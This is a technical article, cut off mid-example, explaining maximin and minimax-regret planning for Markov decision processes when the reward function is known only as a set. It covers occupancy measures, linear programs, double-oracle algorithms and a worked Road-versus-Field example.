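# Maximin and Minimax-Regret Planning over Sets of Reward Functions

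## Planning when the reward function is known only as a set

Planning under reward uncertainty means choosing how to act with only partial knowledge of the objective. In reinforcement learning and operations research, a planner usually receives a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In practice, the planner may have only a set of reward functions, any of which could be the right one, or a probability distribution over such functions. It then needs a rule for choosing a single course of action. Maximin picks the behaviour with the highest guaranteed reward, minimax regret picks the one that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best achievable reward, and expected-value planning picks the one with the highest average reward.

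A reward function may be known only as a set because exact rewards are hard to specify. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people can often say which outcomes they prefer but find it very hard to say by how much, and planning requires a numerical reward for every state and action. People also tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with the later rewards it makes possible, for example by giving a corridor a high reward because it leads to the exit.

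### Policies, values and the occupancy measure

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of the next state, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

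$$V(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

A second way of writing the value makes reward uncertainty much easier to handle. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

$$f(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

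The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can collect all the terms that belong to the same pair and take its reward out as a common factor. What remains is

$$V(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a) = r \cdot f.$$

The value is linear in the reward. The policy and the transitions enter only through $f$, and the reward enters only through $r$.

A small process from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) illustrates this separation. An agent starts in a state $s_0$, moves to either G or B, returns to $s_0$, and repeats this forever. Suppose the agent always reaches the state it chooses, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent is in $s_0$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the discounted frequency of $s_0$ is $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots \approx 5.26$. G and B share the remaining 4.74. A policy that chooses G with probability $x$ therefore has frequency $4.74x$ at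 G and $4.74(1-x)$ at B. If G gives a reward of 1 and the other states give 0, the policy is worth $4.74x$. If B gives the reward instead, the frequencies are unchanged, so the policy is worth $4.74(1-x)$ and the process does not need to be simulated again.

Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The entries must be non-negative, and they must satisfy a conservation law at each state $s'$:

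$$\sum_a f(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a).$$

Time spent in a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, written $F$. Each point of $F$ also gives a policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a)/\sum_b f(s,b)$, with any choice allowed in states the agent never reaches. Grand-Clément draws two consequences. First, policies that use the whole history of states and actions achieve no values that policies using only the current state cannot. Second, finding a good policy becomes a matter of optimising a linear objective over $F$, whereas the value written directly in terms of the policy contains products of probabilities from different states and is harder to optimise. All this requires known transitions, because $F$ depends on $P$.

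### Where reward sets come from and what shape they take

The planner treats every function in the reward set $R$ as possibly true. Some reward sets start with an expert, who may not know the exact penalty for an hour's delay but may be confident that it is between 2 and 5. Such a range for each state-action pair defines a reward set. Asking whether $r(s,a)$ is at least $b$ then narrows the range, since a yes raises the lower end to $b$ and a no lowers the upper end to $b$. Regan and Boutilier note that one can rephrase the question as a choice between two outcomes, one of them a gamble, so that nobody has to assess a reward directly.

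A set of reward functions can also come from observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does, and the answer is rarely unique because the same actions fit many objectives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 result of Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer from behaviour both a person's reward function and the way the person pursues it. An observer therefore has to assume something about how the person pursues the reward. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. A set built from behaviour may thus exclude the true reward, and the guarantees of maximin and minimax regret cover only rewards inside the set.

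When the evidence supports probabilities, a planner can use a posterior, the distribution over reward functions given that evidence. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists posteriors from demonstrations, preferences between demonstrations, and a proxy reward. The proxy reward is the function a designer wrote down, which inverse reward design treats as evidence about the true one. A planner can sample a few hundred functions from a posterior and use them as its reward set.

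One can also build the set without inference by taking a proxy reward and including every reward function within some distance of it. Much depends on the distance measure. A cap on the difference at each state-action pair applies the same limit in every state. A cap on the average difference over the situations the designer had in mind puts no limit on the reward of unfamiliar states, meaning states of a kind absent from those situations.

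The reward sets used in planning mostly have one of three shapes. The simplest is a finite list $\{r_1,\dots,r_K\}$, such as a set of samples from a posterior. A polytope is the set of all $r$ that satisfy a system of linear inequalities $Cr \le d$. These inequalities can link rewards, for instance by requiring that two patches of the same terrain are worth the same or that one outcome is better than another. A rectangular set gives each state-action pair its own lower and upper bound, with no links between pairs. The choice of shape is a substantive assumption, since a rectangular set can contain functions in which one patch of gravel is harmless and the next is ruinous, even if nobody believes that gravel varies that much.

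In principle, a polytope of reward functions can be replaced by the finite list of its corners. The value $r \cdot f$ of a fixed policy is linear in $r$, so it reaches its lowest value over the polytope at a corner. Regret, the best achievable value under $r$ minus the value of the policy, is the largest of many linear functions of $r$, so it reaches its highest value at a corner too. But the list can be too long to use. For example, ten states with four actions each and a reward interval for every state-action pair give $2^{40}$ corners, about a trillion. Regan and Boutilier therefore generate the corners that matter as they go instead of listing them all.

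### The rules and their origins

With occupancy measures in place of policies, each rule takes one line. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest:

$$\max_{f \in F}\ \min_{r \in R}\ r \cdot f.$$

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where $g$ stands for the policy that would have been best had the planner known $r$:

$$\min_{f \in F}\ \max_{r \in R}\ \Big[\max_{g \in F}\, r \cdot g \;-\; r \cdot f\Big].$$

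Expected-value planning needs a probability distribution $p$ over the set and chooses the policy with the highest average value:

$$\max_{f \in F}\ \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\,[\,r \cdot f\,].$$

Maximin and minimax regret require no probabilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, use the term strict uncertainty when one knows only that the truth lies in a set. Rules such as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst x% of cases, lie between the worst case and the average.

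Few people dispute eliminating a policy if another does at least as well under every reward function in the set and better under some. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, finds "no clearly best way to choose" among the remaining policies and presents the same three criteria as the ones that have drawn the most attention.

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician with no probabilities for the possible states of the world should pick the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. By 1945 he had recast the problem as a two-player game against Nature. His only defence was that, because Nature's choice is unknown, it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile, though he did not believe it was.

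Minimax regret grew out of Leonard Savage's review of Wald's 1950 book, which distinguished a poor result from one poorer than could have been achieved, two things Wald had conflated. Maximin guards against the poorest result, while minimax regret guards against the largest shortfall from the best achievable one. The two rules agree if the best achievable value is the same under every reward function, because regret is then a constant minus the value. When that value varies, Savage argued, maximin could lead to absurdity, since in some problems no amount of experimental evidence would change what the statistician did. Savage thought that individuals always have probabilities of some kind and do not need the minimax regret rule, but he recommended it for groups whose members hold different probabilities and must compromise. Giocoli describes him as adopting the word "regret" half-heartedly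 in 1954, and Regan and Boutilier credit him with suggesting the criterion without endorsing it. By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure.

Wald and Savage treated the state of the world as unknown and the value of each outcome as given. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) treated the values as uncertain instead. Their program recommends a product configuration to a user when only upper and lower bounds on the user's utility function are known. In their small example, the bounds leave five feasible configurations with largest possible regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15, and the program recommends the one with 7. A Bayesian would instead put probabilities on the user's possible utility functions. Boutilier and colleagues argue that sensible probabilities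 over the utility functions of many different users are hard to construct, that bounds are easier to obtain, and that a choice that is good on average can still turn out badly for a particular user. Their argument is persuasive when only bounds are available, but someone must still choose those bounds, and the method gives full weight to a reward function just inside them and none to one just outside.

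Regan and Boutilier extended the definition to MDPs by replacing the product with an occupancy measure $f$ and the product's utility with $r \cdot f$. The translation is exact, but it makes the computation harder because there are now infinitely many options and the same reward function has to hold at every step of the process.

### Expected-value planning and the mean reward

For expected-value planning the linearity of the value has a drastic consequence. The occupancy measure does not depend on which reward function is true, so it comes out of the expectation:

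$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\,[\,r \cdot f\,] = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}[\,r\,] \cdot f = \bar r \cdot f.$$

Maximising the average value over a distribution of reward functions is therefore the same as solving one ordinary MDP whose reward is the mean, $\bar r$. Schwarzer and colleagues state this as a lemma, adapted from Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Any standard MDP solver can apply this rule, but the rule ignores how uncertain the reward is. For example, an expected-value planner ranks an action worth exactly 1 equally with an action worth either −999 or 1,001 with equal probability, because both have a mean of 1.

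Many planners maximise expected reward without anyone having chosen that rule. The method of Schwarzer and colleagues trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, using squared error as the loss. Expected squared error is lowest when the network predicts the mean reward given the behaviour, so a policy optimised against its output approximates an expected-value policy. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the method approaches the Bayes-optimal policy as data accumulate. That policy is optimal on average, but the network's single prediction per state doesn't show how widely the possible rewards are spread around the mean.

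The equivalence holds only while the agent learns nothing about the reward as it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, in which one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. If we also assume that both possibilities are equally likely and set $\gamma = 0.9$, each action has a mean reward of one half, and every policy that cannot observe rewards has an expected discounted total of 5. An agent that sees its first reward knows which action to take from then on, so it can achieve an expected total of 9.5. In the basic set-up of reward-uncertain planning, the agent observes states and actions but not rewards, which is the natural assumption for a robot whose sensors don't measure what its designer wants.

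### The route example

An agent can reach its destination by a Road or across a Field. The Road is well known and yields 6 under both reward functions in the set. The Field is unfamiliar, and the two functions, "bad ground" and "good ground", assign it different rewards. The example has two versions. In the gold case, the Field is very valuable if the ground is good and does only modest harm if it is bad. In the lava case, the Field is ruinous if the ground is bad and brings only a modest gain if it is good.

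| Case | Reward function | Road | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | bad ground | 6 | −5 |
| Gold | good ground | 6 | 50 |
| Lava | bad ground | 6 | −100 |
| Lava | good ground | 6 | 10 |

Each figure is the total value of taking that route with certainty. If the agent instead crosses the Field with probability $q$, its occupancy measure puts weight $1-q$ on the Road and $q$ on the Field. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so the policy's value is the average of the two routes' values with these weights. In the gold case this is $6 - 11q$ on bad ground and $6 + 44q$ on good ground. In the lava case it is $6 - 106q$ on bad ground and $6 + 4q$ on good ground. In both cases the Road is better on bad ground and the Field is better on good ground, so neither route can be ruled out until the agent has chosen a decision rule.

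## Maximin planning and the best guaranteed value

A policy's guaranteed value is its lowest value over the reward set $R$, and the maximin policy is the one with the highest guaranteed value. When $R$ is finite, a planner can find this policy by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs with many thousands of variables.

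### The linear program

With reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the task is to maximise $\min_i r_i \cdot f$ over the occupancy measures $f$ in $F$. This objective is not linear, because a different $r_i$ may give the lowest value when $f$ changes. An extra variable $t$, standing for the guarantee, gets round the difficulty:

$$\max_{t,\,f}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le r_i \cdot f \ \ (i = 1,\dots,K), \qquad f \in F.$$

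For a fixed $f$, the largest $t$ that satisfies the constraints is the lowest of the values $r_i \cdot f$. Maximising over $t$ and $f$ together therefore gives the best guaranteed value, and the maximising $f$ gives the policy. The program, which Grand-Clément sets out in his notes, has one variable for each state-action pair plus $t$. Apart from the non-negativity of $f$, it has one constraint for each state and one for each reward function. A list of 200 functions sampled from a posterior thus adds only 200 constraints to the linear program of an ordinary MDP.

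Several policies can share the best guarantee, and some may be worse than others. Suppose there are two reward functions, and one policy is worth 1 under both while another is worth 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Both policies guarantee 1, so the program may return either. Grand-Clément proves that at least one maximin policy is not dominated in this way, namely the one with the highest sum of values among those that reach the best guarantee. A planner can find it by solving a second linear program that fixes $t$ at its optimum and maximises the sum.

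### Randomisation and memory

The best guarantee can require a randomised policy, as Grand-Clément shows with an example that has one state and two actions. Under the reward function $r_1$, the first action gives reward 1 and the second gives 0. Under $r_2$, these rewards are swapped. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$, its value is $x/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_1$ and $(1-x)/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_2$. The guarantee is the smaller of these values, and it is largest at $x = 1/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the even mix guarantees 5, whereas always taking the same action guarantees 0. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the only reason to randomise here is uncertainty about the reward.

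This guarantee is an average over the agent's own coin flips. An agent that flips once and repeats the chosen action forever has the same occupancy measure, on average, as one that flips at every step, so both have a guaranteed value of 5. But the single flip gives an actual total of 10 or 0, while flipping at every step usually gives a total within one or two points of 5. Maximin as defined here ranks the two equally, though anyone who cares about the total in a single run would prefer flipping at every step.

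Unlike randomness, memory does not improve the best guarantee. A policy's guarantee depends only on its occupancy measure, and any occupancy measure produced by a policy that uses the whole history can also be produced by a stationary policy, which uses only the current state. So if $R$ is closed and bounded, some stationary policy achieves the best guarantee.

The result fails when the transitions are uncertain. In the process with states $s_0$, G and B, suppose the agent knows that G gives a reward of 1 but not which of its two actions leads there. The best stationary policy flips a coin at every visit to $s_0$ and guarantees about 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent with memory can flip once, see where it lands, and go to G from then on, which guarantees about 4.29. Memory helps here because the states the agent observes reveal the transitions, whereas they would not reveal an unseen reward.

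Uncertain transitions also make the computation harder. The value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, and finding the best guarantee against just two transition models is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method exists. Researchers usually make the problem tractable by assuming a rectangular set of transition models, in which the probabilities out of one state vary independently of those out of another. Reward sets don't need this assumption if the transitions are known. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the guarantee of a fixed policy can be NP-hard when rewards and transitions are both uncertain and the reward may depend on the next state.

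### From lists to polytopes

For a polytope of reward functions, $Cr \le d$, duality spares the planner from listing the corners. For a fixed $f$, the worst reward function solves a linear program of its own, which minimises $r \cdot f$ subject to $Cr \le d$. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual turns the minimum into a maximum over new variables $y$, one for each inequality:

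$$\min_{Cr \le d} r \cdot f \;=\; \max_{y \ge 0}\ \{-d \cdot y \;:\; C^{\top} y = -f\}.$$

The planner was already maximising over $f$, so the two maximisations merge into a single linear program:

$$\max_{f \in F,\; y \ge 0}\ -d \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{\top} y = -f.$$

The set with a trillion corners, from ten states with four actions each, has only 80 inequalities, so the program needs 80 extra variables, one $y_j$ for each inequality $j$. Relaxing inequality $j$ by a small amount lowers the guarantee by $y_j$ times that amount, so small changes to an inequality with $y_j = 0$ do not affect the guarantee. For sets with curved boundaries, Grand-Clément notes that the same step often leads to a convex program, which is still manageable.

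### The game and the two oracles

Wald pictured a statistician playing against Nature, and maximin planning fits that picture exactly. The planner picks a policy, an opponent picks a reward function, and the opponent loses whatever the planner gains. Because $r \cdot f$ is linear in each player's choice, the order of play makes no difference when $R$ is convex, closed and bounded:

$$\max_{f \in F}\ \min_{r \in R}\ r \cdot f \;=\; \min_{r \in R}\ \max_{f \in F}\ r \cdot f.$$

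$R$ is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. This condition matters in the one-state example. If the opponent moves first and can choose only $r_1$ or $r_2$, the planner picks the right action and collects 10. If the opponent can also choose the halfway function, which pays one half for either action, the planner collects 5, the same amount the even mix guarantees.

The equality implies that there is a worst reward function $r^*$, possibly an average of several members of the original list, for which every maximin policy is optimal. A maximin planner therefore acts like an expected-value planner with the least favourable probabilities. But a policy that is optimal for $r^*$ need not be maximin. Every policy is optimal for the halfway function, including the two that guarantee nothing, so solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r^*$ is not enough to find the maximin policy.

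In some problems the opponent is real. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, consider a robot that must cross a building while an opponent watches with hidden sensors. Each placement of the sensors gives a different cost function (a cost is a negative reward), because a location has a higher cost when a sensor can see it. In one instance the opponent could put one sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The robot's best plan was to choose at random among several paths to three possible goals. The opponent's best plan was to choose at random too, almost always among four placements with probabilities of 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28.

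Maximin can also be appropriate without an opponent. McMahan and colleagues imagine a contest for welding robots with three judges, any of whom can eliminate a robot. One prefers speed, one low power consumption and one precision. A robot has to satisfy all three, so only its lowest score counts. The case for maximin is much weaker when a designer has a single true objective but is unsure which of three it is, because two of the three scores then have no consequences.

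McMahan and colleagues treat the problem as a matrix game with one row for each deterministic policy and one column for each cost function. The full matrix is far too large to write down. Their double-oracle algorithm works with a small part of it, and relies on two subroutines, called oracles, that each find a best reply to a fixed opponent. In terms of rewards, it runs as follows:

1. Keep a short list of policies and a short list of reward functions, and solve the small game between them. The solution is a mix of policies and a mix of reward functions.
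2. Average the reward functions according to their mix, solve the resulting ordinary MDP, and add the optimal policy to the list. Its value is a ceiling on the best guarantee.
3. Find the reward function under which the current mix of policies does worst, and add it to the list. The value there is what the mix already guarantees.
4. Stop when the ceiling and the guarantee are close enough, and otherwise return to step 1.

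If a round adds nothing new to either list, the ceiling and the guarantee are equal and the mix is a maximin policy. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many deterministic policies and reward functions. In the worst case, the algorithm adds all of them to the lists and takes longer than solving the whole game directly. McMahan and colleagues expected most policies never to enter the list, since there is no reason to consider robot paths with loops or long detours.

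They tested the algorithm on maps of one building. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 sensor placements, the full linear program took 56.8 seconds and the double-oracle algorithm took 1.9. With 328 placements on the same grid, the times were 104.2 and 8.4 seconds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, they were 8,713 and 18.3 seconds. The last comparison overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the linear-programming software ran low on memory on the larger maps and the double-oracle times leave out some of the overhead of calling that software. The first two comparisons suggest that the algorithm is 12 to 30 times faster. It speeds up planning most when a fast special-purpose solver exists for a single reward function, as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm did here.

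The second oracle matters when the list of reward functions is long. Placing two sensors among 100 locations gives 4,950 cost functions, and storing them all may be impractical. A version that uses only the planner's oracle has to handle all of them in each round, and it was slower than the double-oracle version on every test problem.

### Agents that can observe their rewards

In the one-state example, seeing the first reward raises the agent's total from 5 to 9.5, as it did under expected-value planning. If the agent picks its first action at random, the 9.5 is guaranteed for either reward function, so the agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to them. A stationary policy is no longer enough, because the agent has to remember what it saw.

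Now let $R$ also contain every average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. The guarantee does not change for an agent that sees no rewards, since the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward and is lowest at $r_1$ or $r_2$. But it drops from 9.5 to 5 for an agent that sees its rewards, because the true function may be the halfway average, under which both actions give a reward of one half at every step and the agent can learn nothing useful. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when $R$ is convex, closed and bounded, seeing the rewards does not raise the best guarantee, and a stationary policy still reaches it.

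Such an agent can still benefit from using its rewards. In the enlarged set, the agent that observes its rewards and adapts also guarantees 5, and it earns more than 5 under every function except the halfway one. The stationary even mix earns 5 under all of them. Maximin ranks the two equally because it compares only their lowest values. The linear program with tied solutions has the same defect, and here searching only stationary policies would not reveal it.

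Learning from rewards also makes planning much harder. McMahan and colleagues point out that the true cost function then becomes a hidden state and the observed costs become evidence about it, which makes the task a partially observable MDP, a kind of problem known to be difficult. Without observations, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time, but the robot never plans to check whether a corridor is under surveillance before taking it. Ignoring observations does no harm if they come too late to use, as in a game that the robot loses as soon as a sensor detects it.

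### Dependence on the starting state

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is optimal from every starting state. Maximin policies don't have this property in general, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. There are two states and two actions, and only the first reward counts ($\gamma = 0$). A single unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 fixes all the uncertain rewards:

| | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
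|---|---|---|
| State $s_0$ | $1 - t$ | $-1$ |
| State $s_1$ | $0$ | $2t - 1$ |

From $s_1$, action $a_1$ gives 0 for certain, while $a_2$ gives $-1$ if $t = 0$. The maximin choice is $a_1$, with a guarantee of 0. Now suppose that the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of $a_1$ in the two states. The expected reward is linear in $t$, so its lowest value is at $t = 0$ or $t = 1$, and the guarantee is

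$$\min\left\{\, x + \frac{y}{2} - 1,\ \ \frac{x - y}{2} \,\right\}.$$

Both terms rise with $x$, so $x = 1$ is optimal. The guarantee is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\min\{y,\, 1-y\}$, which is highest at $y = 1/2$, where it equals one quarter. Always playing $a_1$ in $s_1$, the best choice for an agent that starts there, guarantees 0. Playing $a_1$ in $s_0$ gives the most reward when $t$ is low, and playing $a_2$ in $s_1$ gives the most when $t$ is high, so with an even mix in $s_1$ the two effects cancel and the agent expects one quarter whatever $t$ is.

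An agent that replans midway may therefore abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent begins in a waiting state, and chance then moves it to $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability. We ignore discounting over that step. From the waiting state, the best plan is $a_1$ in $s_0$ and an even mix in $s_1$. But if the agent reaches $s_1$ and solves the maximin problem again with the same reward set, the best plan is $a_1$ for certain. An agent that always replans this way plays $a_1$ in both states, so its guarantee from the waiting state is 0 instead of one quarter. Both calculations are correct. The mix hedges against a poor result in $s_0$, and the agent no longer needs that hedge once it is in $s_1$.

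The same problem can arise without a coin flip. If the agent passes through $s_0$ and then $s_1$, without discounting, the original plan guarantees one half. An agent that forgets $s_0$ when it replans in $s_1$ switches to $a_1$ and guarantees 0. Keeping a running total of what the agent has earned under each reward function, and including that total when replanning, would help here. It does not help with the coin flip, because the reward that justified the mix is in a branch that the agent never entered. The agent would have to compute its policy once and keep to it, or at least remember the earlier problem. This matters in practice because many robots recompute their plans every few steps.

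### Independent intervals and planning step by step

The problem disappears if the reward set is rectangular, with an independent interval for each state-action pair. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be the lower bound of each interval. Occupancy measures are never negative, so lowering any reward can only lower the value of a policy. The function with every reward at its lower bound is itself a member of the set, and it is the worst case for every policy at once:

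$$\max_{f \in F}\ \min_{r \in R}\ r \cdot f \;=\; \max_{f \in F}\ \ell \cdot f.$$

Maximin planning is then the same as solving one ordinary MDP with reward $\ell$. The agent does not need to randomise, one policy is best from every starting state, and replanning does no harm.

This simplicity comes from the strong assumption that rewards vary independently. In the one-state example, independent intervals from 0 to 1 allow both actions to have reward 0 at once, which happens under neither $r_1$ nor $r_2$. The best guarantee falls from 5 to 0, and every policy achieves it. In the two-state example, independent intervals allow $a_1$ in $s_0$ to have reward 0, as if $t$ were 1, while $a_2$ in $s_1$ has reward $-1$, as if $t$ were 0, so the quarter is lost. Only the lower bounds affect the plan, so raising an action's best case from 10 to 10,000 never changes it. For the same reason, if the set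 lets every reward differ from a proxy by up to the same margin, the planner chooses the same policy as it would for the proxy, because the worst case lowers every policy's total by the same amount.

A common claim about maximin depends on this assumption, often without saying so. Regan and Boutilier describe maximin as suited to dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time, because it "can be decomposed over decision stages". A step-by-step calculation picks the worst reward separately in each state:

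$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\ \min_{r \in R}\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

This recursion can use a different $r$ for the minimum in each state. It is sure to give the right answer if the opponent may choose a reward separately in each state. The rewards of different actions within one state may still depend on each other, in which case the recursion solves a small game in each state. In the one-state example it gives $v = 1/2 + 0.9v$, so $v = 5$, which is correct. In the two-state example the same $t$ applies to both states, and the recursion recommends $a_1$ everywhere with a value of 0, missing the plan that guarantees one quarter. Its value is still a valid guarantee, because allowing extra reward functions can only lower a minimum, but it may be far below the best one.

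Regan and Boutilier reject this decomposition for minimax regret because it gives the adversary too much power by letting it set rewards independently at each stage. The objection applies equally to maximin. The linear program at the start of this section needs no decomposition because it holds each reward function fixed throughout the process.

The opponent's extra power comes from being able to respond to the state. McMahan and colleagues observe that an opponent who draws a new cost function from the same distribution at every step does no more damage on average than one who draws once at the start, but an opponent who sees the agent's current state before choosing can do more. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for uncertain transitions, showing that an opponent who responds to the state is as powerful as if the transitions out of each state varied independently. A planner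 who minimises rewards step by step, as in one form of planning for the Lavaland test world of inverse reward design, is therefore guarding against a reward function that may change as the agent moves.

### The route example

For the choice between Road and Field, the linear program has two constraints. If the agent crosses the Field with probability $q$, the program maximises $t$ subject to

$$\text{gold: } \ t \le 6 - 11q,\ \ t \le 6 + 44q, \qquad\qquad \text{lava: } \ t \le 6 - 106q,\ \ t \le 6 + 4q.$$

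In both cases, the bad-ground constraint is tighter for every $q$ above 0, and its bound falls as $q$ rises. Maximin therefore sets $q = 0$ and takes the Road, with a guarantee of 6.

Mixing does not help here, although it did in the one-state example. There, each action did badly under a different reward function, so mixing them raised the guaranteed value. Here, the Road yields 6 on either ground. Bad ground is the worst case for every mix, and the Road does better there than the Field, so any chance of taking the Field lowers the guaranteed value.

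In the lava case, choosing the Road gives up at most 4 (10 minus 6) and avoids a possible loss of 106 relative to the Road. In the gold case, it gives up a possible gain of 44 and avoids a possible loss of 11. Neither possible gain affects the maximin choice, which would still be the Road even if the Field were worth a million on good ground and 5.9 on bad ground.

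## Minimax-regret planning and how it is computed

When the Field is worth a million on good ground and 5.9 on bad ground, a minimax-regret planner crosses it, while a maximin planner takes the Road. On bad ground, crossing the Field yields 0.1 less than taking the Road, but on good ground, taking the Road yields almost a million less than crossing the Field. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best policy for the same reward function, so a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

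### The regret game

The best achievable value under the reward function $r$ is $V^*(r) = \max_{g \in F} r \cdot g$, so the regret of a policy $f$ is $V^*(r) - r \cdot f$. A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret over $R$, and the minimax regret of the set is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves. Regan and Boutilier describe the problem as a game in which the planner first picks a policy $f$. An adversary who sees $f$ then picks a reward function $r$ from $R$ and a policy $g$ that is optimal for $r$, and the planner loses $r \cdot g - r \cdot f$.

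If the chosen policy has maximum regret $\delta$, then no policy beats it by more than $\delta$ under any reward function in $R$. This guarantee requires no probabilities over $R$, but it is only relative. A policy with a maximum regret of 4 may be worth −1,000 under some reward function, if no policy is worth more than −996 there. Minimax regret also compares regret under different reward functions, so those functions must be in common units.

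In the one-state example, the best achievable value is 10 under both reward functions. The even mix is worth 5 under each, so its maximum regret is 5, while always taking the same action has a maximum regret of 10. Minimax regret and maximin agree here, as Savage noted they must when the best achievable value is constant. They differ when the two rewards vary independently between 0 and 1. Every policy then guarantees only 0, so maximin ranks them all equally. Minimax regret still selects the even mix, because the adversary can set one reward to 1 and the other to 0, which gives the mix a regret of 5 and always taking the wrong action a regret of 10.

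### A finite list of reward functions

Minimax regret is easy to compute when $R$ is a finite list $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the transitions are known and the agent may randomise. The planner first solves one ordinary MDP for each reward function and records the optimal values $v_i = V^*(r_i)$. These numbers do not depend on the planner's own policy, so one linear program finishes the job:

$$\min_{\delta,\,f}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \ge v_i - r_i \cdot f \ \ (i = 1,\dots,K), \qquad f \in F.$$

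Setting every $v_i$ to zero turns the minimax-regret program into the maximin program. For 200 reward functions sampled from a posterior, minimax regret therefore requires solving 200 more ordinary MDPs than maximin, to find the $v_i$. Memory does not help the agent here either, since regret depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure.

In the route example, the regrets of the two routes are as follows.

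| Case | Reward function | Regret of the Road | Regret of the Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | bad ground | 0 | 11 |
| Gold | good ground | 44 | 0 |
| Lava | bad ground | 0 | 106 |
| Lava | good ground | 4 | 0 |

An agent that cannot randomise takes the Field in the gold case, with a maximum regret of 11, and the Road in the lava case, with a maximum regret of 4. If an agent can randomise and crosses the Field with probability $q$, its regret in the gold case is $11q$ on bad ground and $44(1-q)$ on good ground. These are equal at $q = 0.8$, where the maximum regret is 8.8. In the lava case, the corresponding regrets are $106q$ and $4(1-q)$, which are equal at $q \approx 0.036$, where the maximum regret is 3.85.

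Randomising seems a poor choice in the lava case. It lowers the maximum regret by only 0.15, but it makes the agent cross possibly ruinous ground in 3.6% of runs. The bound of 3.85 is an average over the agent's random choices, and a run that crosses bad ground scores 106 less than taking the Road. Mixing does not help maximin in this example because the worst case is always bad ground, where the Road is better. It helps minimax regret because each route is the wrong one on some ground.

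One can also read the minimax-regret policy as the choice of an expected-value planner with particular beliefs. If the reward function is drawn from a distribution $p$ with mean $\bar r$, the smallest expected regret the planner can achieve is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}[V^*(r)] - V^*(\bar r),$$

which is the expected gain from learning the reward function before acting. Expected regret is linear in the planner's $f$ and in the adversary's $p$, so the order of play makes no difference, and minimax regret equals the largest such gain over all distributions. In the gold case the distribution puts probability 0.2 on good ground. Both routes then average 6, an agent that knew the ground would average 14.8, and the difference is 8.8. Maximin corresponds to the beliefs that make the planner's prospects worst, and minimax regret to the beliefs under which information about the reward is worth most.

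Replanning can undo a minimax-regret policy, as it can a maximin policy. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and acts once. An unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1 fixes the rewards:

| | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_0$ | 0 | $4t - 1$ |
| State $s_1$ | 0 | $4t - 3$ |

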